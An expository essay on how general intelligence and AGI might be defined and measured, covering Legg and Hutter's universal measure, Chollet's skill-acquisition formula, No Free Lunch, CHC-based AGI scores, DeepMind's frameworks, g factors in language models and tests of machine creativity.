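Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every input. If a 500-bit program prints a description of an environment, then K for that environment is at most 500. Showing that K is exactly 500 would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running however long we wait. A program that is still running might eventually print the same description or might run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the measure only asymptotically computable, and say that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

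One way around the problem is to count a program's running time as well as its length. A program that runs too long then doesn't count as simple, so the examiner can stop waiting for it. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the late 1990s, uses a measure of this kind to grade letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. Tests on human volunteers gave intuitively reasonable results, but Legg and Hutter objected that the puzzles are passive, since people solving them never have to act and then deal with what happens next.

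In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an interactive version, the anytime test. It approximates Υ with a finite sample of environments and, like the C-test, uses a form of complexity that a computer can calculate. The agent starts with very simple environments, and the difficulty depends on how well it does. The test leaves out random environments and those in which one early mistake can kill the agent, since neither would reveal much about the agent's ability. An examiner can stop the test at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test was meant to put animals, people and machines on the same scale, however fast or slow they are.

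That aim proved hard to achieve. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that a prototype, judging from its results, did not measure intelligence properly. Sampling doesn't remove the dependence on a reference machine either, because examiners still have to generate the environments in some language. *Artificiality's First Exam* chooses a large language model as the reference machine for a C-test, so whatever the model can produce from a short input counts as simple.

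### Chollet's definition

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that people can measure intelligence only over a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range they can assess at present. He therefore rejects the search for a scale that ignores humans. He also separates intelligence from skill. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and the resulting program may be useless at anything else. So Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the built-in knowledge and experience it uses.

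In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega\,\theta\sum_{C}p(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The formula averages over the tasks T in the scope, which is the set of valuable tasks the system can learn. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback a system goes through in training, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill level, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

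The fraction is the main part of the formula. GD is generalisation difficulty, P stands for priors, which are what the system knows about the task before training, and E is experience. Chollet measures all of them with program lengths, as Legg and Hutter do. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let H(S) be its complexity. Let R be the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, and let X₀ be the system before training. A vertical bar means that a program may use what stands after it for free. Then

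$$GD=\frac{H(S\mid R,X_0)}{H(S)},\qquad P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid X_0)}{H(S)}$$

P is the share of the solution that the system had at the start. GD is the share still missing from the original system and the simplest program that fits the training, taken together. (This follows Chollet's formula, though his wording describes GD as the share that these two explain.) E is the total relevant new information that the system receives over all steps of training, again as a share of H(S).

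A small example shows what generalisation difficulty is. Suppose a system learns from two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The simplest rule that fits them labels positive numbers "true". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right. Chollet argues that the shortest program for past data discards information that might be needed later, so a good learner has to keep more information than it needed to fit that data.

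To compare learners, take one task whose solution has a complexity of 100 bits, and set ω and θ to 1. A quick learner and a slow learner both start with 20 of the 100 bits, so P is 0.2. They go through the same lessons, which leave 50 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5. The quick learner needs 30 bits of information from the lessons. The slow learner needs to hear everything several times and takes in 80 bits in total, because Chollet counts repeated information again if the system failed to absorb it the first time. A ready-made solver starts with the whole solution:

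| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ready-made solver | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All of them can eventually do the task, but the quick learner scores twice as much as the slow one, and the solver scores zero. If the quick learner reached the required skill under only half of the possible curricula, its score would drop to 0.5, the same as the slow learner's.

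The two formulas differ most clearly in how a ready-made solver scores. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that an agent could come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table. Under Chollet's formula, such a table would be almost all prior knowledge, so it would score close to zero.

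Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's differ less on efficiency than they seem to. Legg and Hutter argue that efficiency does not belong in a definition of intelligence, since a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their argument concerns computing resources, whereas Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure also tests how quickly an agent learns from data, since a slow learner misses rewards early on.

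Chollet's formula is not presented as universal, but its result depends more on the evaluator's choices. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, while its rival scores 0.5 on both. If the tasks have equal value, the first system wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If the evaluator triples the value of the second task, the rival wins by 1.0 to 0.8. The result also still depends on the reference machine, because H does, although Chollet treats the effect as a constant.

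No one can calculate the formula's terms exactly, either. Chollet admits that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and suggests using the basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that psychologists think humans are born with. His ARC puzzles rest on those assumptions, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept can be reduced to it.

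### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics think no formula of this sort could work because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which Hassabis mentioned in his reply to LeCun. To see a simple version of the theorem, suppose a shop is either open or closed each day, and an observer has seen it open from Monday to Friday. Four weekend timetables fit these observations, and the shop is open on Saturday in two of them. If all four are equally likely, no method can do better than a coin toss at predicting whether the shop will open on Saturday.

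*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general form. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, then

$$k^{\,n-m}$$

rules still fit. For any input that the learner hasn't seen, each of the k outputs is correct under exactly the same number of those rules. So if all rules are equally likely, every learning method has the same expected error on unseen cases, (k − 1)/k, however clever it is and however much it has seen.

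The no free lunch theorem shows that no learner is better than another on average over all possible problems if every problem counts equally. So anything that learns successfully must favour some patterns over others. Chollet thinks the same is true of people, and he sees their inborn assumptions as the source of their ability to learn, not a limit on it.

But the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't imply that general intelligence is impossible, or that a specialist must beat a generalist on the problems that actually occur. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorem as proof that no general-purpose algorithm exists. Yet the proof treats all rules as equally likely, and almost all of those rules have no pattern, whereas shops that open every weekday usually have some regular arrangement for Saturdays. *Overfitting has a limitation*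 (2025) discusses another version of the theorem, in which a learner does worst when every possible input is equally likely, and repeats a common observation that real inputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that a preference for simple rules is enough to learn wherever the true rule is simple, which is the case in a great many subjects.

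Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. That seems right, but it means the weights need to be justified. Once simple environments count for more, some agents are better than others. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, though, so it can't be used to argue against someone who prefers a different reference machine or a different set of valuable tasks.

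### AGI relative to a task distribution

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this dependence part of the definition. A system counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The system must also meet nine conditions. It has to succeed on most tasks, adapt within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and cope with small disturbances. It also has to pursue high-level goals, gain from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

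A short proof shows that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the distribution of tasks. A system that does well on one task and badly on another can pass if the distribution contains only the first task, but fails if it contains only the second. Majumdar concludes that a claim such as "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the distribution. The same reasoning would apply to people, all of whom fail at something. Ordinary claims often leave such things unstated too, so the conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. "She's a fast runner" has no truth value until someone settles whether the comparison is with schoolchildren or Olympic athletes. Context usually settles that, but it often doesn't settle which distribution a claim about AGI refers to.

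Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can cost a system its AGI status. The theorem proves something weaker, because the size of the change needed depends on how close the system already is to the failure limit. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks and it currently fails on 1%. Adding tasks that it always fails would disqualify it only once they made up a little over 4% of the total. A system that already fails on 4.9% would be disqualified once such tasks made up about 0.1%.

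Majumdar proves that no program can correctly determine from every agent's description whether the agent is AGI, even when the distribution and everything else are fixed. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar therefore assumes that at least one agent qualifies and at least one doesn't, and that agents and tasks have finite descriptions that a computer can run.

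The result depends on these assumptions. Rice's theorem is about unrestricted programs, which may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If there were finitely many tasks and every attempt had to finish within an hour, an evaluator could run the agent on all of them. Even where the result holds, it rules out only a method that judges every agent correctly. Evaluators could still prove that a particular system qualifies, or draw a thousand tasks from the agreed distribution and estimate how often the system fails. Engineers test ordinary software in the same way, although Rice's theorem applies to that too.

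### Where inventiveness comes in

Legg and Hutter treat creativity as relevant only if it affects performance, though they expect it to help a great deal in difficult environments. An agent gets credit for an invention when the invention earns reward. This avoids Deutsch's problem with lists of acceptable answers, because a simulated river could reward any dam that holds without containing a design for one. But Υ is a single total, in which a reward for a new kind of dam counts the same as a reward for a memorised one. The weights also favour simple environments. If the shortest description of a world with rivers, timber and floods took even 50 bits, an agent's performance there could add less than a million-billionth to Υ.

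Chollet's formula comes closer to measuring inventiveness, which means producing something that nobody supplied. Its generalisation difficulty term measures how much of a solution was in neither the original system nor the simplest solution to its training tasks. A system that had the honeycomb dam in its training data would get little credit for building one, while a system that worked it out from a few observations of bees and beavers would get a lot. Even so, an evaluator has to put dam-building in the scope, decide what it's worth and specify how strong the dam must be. A system that chose its own problem, as Deutsch requires, would get no credit for choosing it. The formula also measures novelty only against what the system and its developers started with, so a machine that worked out the honeycomb dam a century after others had built one could score as highly as the first inventor.

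## How is breadth measured against human abilities?

Legg and Hutter count every environment that a computer could simulate, and Chollet leaves the choice of tasks to the evaluator. Tasks can also come from the work of psychologists, who have been testing human abilities for more than a century. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used that work to build an AGI score, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 got 27% and its successor GPT-5 got 57%. Their score measures breadth, which is not why psychologists originally called intelligence "general".

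### Spearman's g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor, which he called g, contributed to performance on all the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities somebody has.

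A correlation of 1 means one score predicts another perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance, or spread in the scores, that the prediction accounts for. Two tests with a correlation of 0.67 therefore share 0.67², or about 45%, of their variance. That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so plenty of people will do well on one test and only moderately on the other.

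Researchers can combine scores from a set of tests into the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This total is the first principal component. According to Krakauer, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. The g factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95.

None of this proves that people have a single all-purpose faculty. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. The same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with the other tests. This explanation is close to the bundle of mental procedures that Yudkowsky allowed for.

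A strong g also cannot show that anyone has broad abilities, because it describes differences within a group. Suppose three students score 10, 20 and 30 out of 100 on every test. The tests correlate perfectly, although all three students do badly on all of them. If all three had scored 100 on every test, their scores would not differ, so there would be no correlation to calculate.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

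The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges human abilities in three layers. The top layer is the general factor. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and acquired knowledge. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as induction or quickly finding a path through a maze.

Psychologists worked out these layers with factor analysis, which finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who remember digits well also tend to remember words well, but are only slightly better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, the analysis will separate memory from spatial ability. The weaker link between memory and spatial scores is part of the evidence for a general factor above both. John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies set out the hierarchy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that almost all the major individually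 administered intelligence tests have since moved towards designs based on CHC.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of the body, and over 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, left out six physical or sensory abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs.

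### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score:

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete? | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
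| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
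| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, copy text and react quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some papers give GPT-5's total as 58%, which is an earlier figure. The current scores for the ten abilities add up to 57%.

Many of the tests are easy for people. One is to say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and another is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in twenty seconds. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker has to work out a sorting rule after being told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got no points for any of these. But it got full marks for mathematics, where the tests go no further than calculus and school competitions, so a system that proved new theorems couldn't score higher.

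The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders might give the same system different scores. Full marks represent somebody who has mastered all the tasks, which is more than a typical university graduate could manage.

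In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their scores that November. The 57% describes GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and a 2026 model could have a very different profile.

GPT-5's worst score was zero, for long-term memory storage. The tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and the main conflict in a film from last weekend. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that such models stop learning when their training ends, so each new session starts from the same point. Developers partly get around this by lengthening the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strength in working memory hides the lack of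 storage. They argue that it is expensive and won't work for projects that build up context over days or weeks.

The ten abilities also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when given the puzzles as text instead of images. GPT-5 may therefore have lost points for reasoning because it had trouble seeing the puzzles. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Weak perception also lowers scores for working memory and speed, since several of those tests use pictures or sounds.

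Even the number of abilities affects the total score. McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had kept storage and retrieval together and weighted the nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC to build a generality score, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A program that averaged 80% on the cognitive half and had no body would score 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes CHC, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later choices of tests and weights for machines. A century of evidence for CHC doesn't show that each ability should count for exactly a tenth.

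### How the aggregation rule changes the score

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. They concede that an AI that scored 90% in total but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

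Other aggregation rules are much less forgiving. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is just the lowest score. The table shows these rules for GPT-5's profile, with each ability on a scale from 0 to 100%, and for a hypothetical model that differs only in scoring 30% for storage:

| Rule | GPT-5 | With storage at 30% |
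|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

A modest improvement in one ability adds 3 points under the first rule and 54 under the second.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single rule by averaging over a range of them. If the scores are s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+s_2^{\,p}+\dots+s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

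With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. If p keeps falling, the result gets closer and closer to the minimum. Fourati's coherence score is the average of all the means between p = −1 and p = 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp$$

This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, using the earlier profile with a total of 58%.

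Most of GPT-5's drop from 58% to 24% comes from one ability, memory storage. The hypothetical model with 30% for storage would have a coherence score of about 54%, only 6 points below its arithmetic mean. The 24% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A zero would make half the range of means zero, so he replaces it with one millionth of full marks, which is also why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. Nobody can measure memory storage precisely enough to tell one millionth of full marks from 1%, yet using 1% would raise GPT-5's coherence score to about 36%.

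In support of his measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on it. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. Fourati also applied his measure to 17 benchmarks and got 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. None of these benchmarks tested long-term memory storage, so the 67% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%. Fourati warns that no percentage can represent progress towards AGI if the tests leave out essential abilities.

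The choice of rule also matters within each ability. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the same tests would give 19%. The difference is mainly due to the card-sorting test, which is worth only one of the framework's hundred points.

Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, but it is difficult to decide which areas are essential. A blind person plainly has general intelligence, but would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall if the scores were combined using the geometric mean or the minimum. The arithmetic mean avoids that result, but an inability to learn anything new would then lower the overall score no more than an inability to see. A better rule would need evidence about which abilities can substitute for one another, and neither Fourati nor Hendrycks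 and colleagues have much of it.

### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a grid that separates depth from breadth. The rows are levels of performance (depth), and the two columns, narrow and general, show generality (breadth). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that generality here means the range of tasks at which a system reaches a chosen level of performance.

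*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the levels above "Emerging", where Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is classed as a Virtuoso among narrow systems. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most tasks.

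"Most" is another aggregation rule. A system could be useless at a minority of tasks and still qualify, so GPT-5's score of zero for storage wouldn't necessarily rule it out. Whether it does depends on how evaluators divide up the tasks. Failing to remember last week's work hardly matters if that is one task among a hundred, but the same weakness could make the system fail most tasks if evaluators count every job that requires such memory separately.

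The grid also barely distinguishes systems of intermediate breadth. A program that only plays checkers and one that translates forty languages would both count as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way division and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

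In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg published a more detailed scheme of ten mental faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

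Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions it hasn't seen. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues present these percentages as a profile and don't combine them into one number. They criticise earlier schemes, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

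They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. But most people would fail this test. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024. The positive correlations Spearman found between abilities make passing more common. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one person in eleven would pass. A system that barely passed would still be more evenly capable than most people.

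In the AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues regard an internet search as a contortion that hides unreliable memory. In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may not be separable. They accept that this makes the result depend on the harness. Using tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, since a system that looks up a historical date doesn't show that it remembers the date. They require at least that people in the comparison group get the same tools. Krakauer also favours including tools, and compares testing a model without them to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write.

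Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately. They also leave out creativity, because creative work is supposed to be both new and good, and they think quality is hard to judge objectively, especially in something with no precedent. They would test related abilities instead, such as producing many different ideas. Someone who has never invented anything that worked could do well on such tests, and also on the tasks in the AGI score that come closest to measuring creativity, such as listing uses for a pencil or ways to get a reluctant child to go to school.

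The profiles published by Burnell and colleagues describe hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. They found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build new evaluations that would help fill these gaps, hosted on Kaggle, a website for data science contests.

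### Do language models have a g factor?

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They called it general achievement rather than intelligence, because the models seemed to draw on acquired knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning.

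Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering 2019 to 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far more than it does in humans.

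Part of this is due to timing. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together when old and new models are compared. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share dropped to 77%. Even the remaining share could reflect something other than a shared ability. He warns that most models learn from overlapping internet text, and that companies tune them for well-known benchmarks.

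His title refers to the decline in the share of variance among models that the first component explains. On four benchmarks, that share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the following six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards, when models specialised for reasoning appeared. He attributes the decline to companies taking different approaches after a period when they had all built larger versions of much the same thing.

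However, the 92% comes from eight models, the 80% from seven and the 64% from only four. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if every score were random. Krakauer says the four-model result is only descriptive and that he couldn't test it statistically. The earlier decline, between the first two periods, has somewhat better support. On the set of five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, but with only seven models in each period.

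Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from each model's scores and examined what remained. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, such as knowledge at the expense of programming. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. His general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What remains must add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

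He infers from the decline in g that AI is developing towards a more varied set of abilities, not towards AGI. This follows only if AGI means that abilities are strongly correlated. Suppose two models start out equal, then one improves at mathematics and the other at programming. The correlation between the two subjects falls, yet each model can do more than before. A weaker g would show that models are becoming less alike in their strengths, but every model could still be getting broader.

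### Strange intelligence

Spearman's analysis, CHC and DeepMind's faculties all start from human abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that machine abilities needn't divide up the way human ones do. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

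One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, yet a program that recognised the original will confidently mislabel the new version. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

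They also reject any single scale of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at goals in many environments, but they see no neutral way to list or weight all the goals and environments. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give a very different number. GPT-5's 57%, 61% and 24% are a mild example of this, since all three figures come from essentially the same test results.

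Human tests might also miss abilities that matter for machines. Factor analysis detects only abilities in which people differ. If all healthy adults had an ability to the same degree, it would produce no variance, and so no factor, however much they relied on it. A machine might lack that ability. A machine with a high IQ score may also lack the other abilities that accompany a high score in people.

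Hendrycks and colleagues justify their approach by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute that, because they think apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at some human skills, such as spelling. But humans are still the only example that everyone in this debate about AGI's definition could start from. Deutsch and Yudkowsky disagree about whether apes have general intelligence, and even LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, compares machines with humans. Psychologists also have more tests and data for human abilities than for any others.

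That is a good reason to start with human abilities, but it doesn't show that a machine needs all of them. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human thinking may be irrelevant to AI, and that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. They also say researchers still have to establish how much each faculty matters for practical work. To test this for long-term memory storage, researchers could give the same month-long project to one system that learns as it goes and another that can only search its own notes. If the second did just as well, its score of zero for storage would be a poor reason to deny that it was generally intelligent.

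## How could one tell that a machine has invented something?

Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of DeepMind's framework because they thought its quality was hard to judge objectively. But anyone who defines general intelligence by what humans can invent still has to decide whether a particular theorem, tool or explanation from a machine counts as an invention. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as new.

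### New to whom?

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguished two senses of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative in the psychological sense but not the historical one, because the result has been known for more than two thousand years. Boden cared more about the psychological sense, because being the first to have an idea can be an accident.

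A modern example comes from 23 November 2026, when Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give slightly different bounds. If neither system had access to the other's work, both were equally creative in the psychological sense, and Anthropic's was historically creative only because it came a few hours earlier.

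Checking historical novelty takes a literature search. Checking psychological novelty means knowing what was in a model's training data, which can be harder. In October 2025 the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found solutions that others had already published, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Other cases are less clear. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), Aaronson describes how GPT-5 suggested a function that got him past an obstacle in his research. He wrote that the model might have seen something similar in training, but that he would have called a student clever for suggesting it.

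Boden also distinguished kinds of creativity by how people arrive at an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in Yudkowsky's honeycomb dam. Exploratory creativity finds something new, such as a chess opening, within accepted rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they couldn't before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms and got new geometries.

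The boundary between exploring and transforming depends on which rules we mean. A correct proof never breaks the rules of logic, so by those rules every proof is exploratory. But mathematicians may have spent decades applying a much smaller set of methods to a problem, and a proof from outside that set can change what they try next.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in his 1950 paper that original human work might also be just the result of teaching and well-known principles. He added that machines often surprised him, but admitted that this was largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. Surprise is therefore a poor test of invention, because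 it depends on how much the observer has worked out beforehand.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test in 2001. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if:

- it produces some output, such as a story;
- the output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fault;
- the machine's designers, or others with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output from its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

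Brutus, a story-writing program by Bringsjord and Ferrucci, failed the test because they could explain its stories by what they had built into it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against proposed tests of general intelligence, including this one, but its only evidence for this test comes from earlier GPT models.

Language models meet the third condition too easily. Their outputs depend on billions of numbers adjusted in training, not on rules written by their developers, and nobody can fully trace a given output back through those numbers. A model could therefore pass with a dull limerick or a mistake in arithmetic. If researchers later worked out exactly how a model had produced a brilliant proof, that proof would stop counting, although nothing about it had changed. A defender of the test could accept a looser explanation, such as "it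 learned from a great deal of text", but then no language model could pass. The result depends on what counts as an explanation, and in either case the test measures the designers' knowledge more than the machine's inventiveness.

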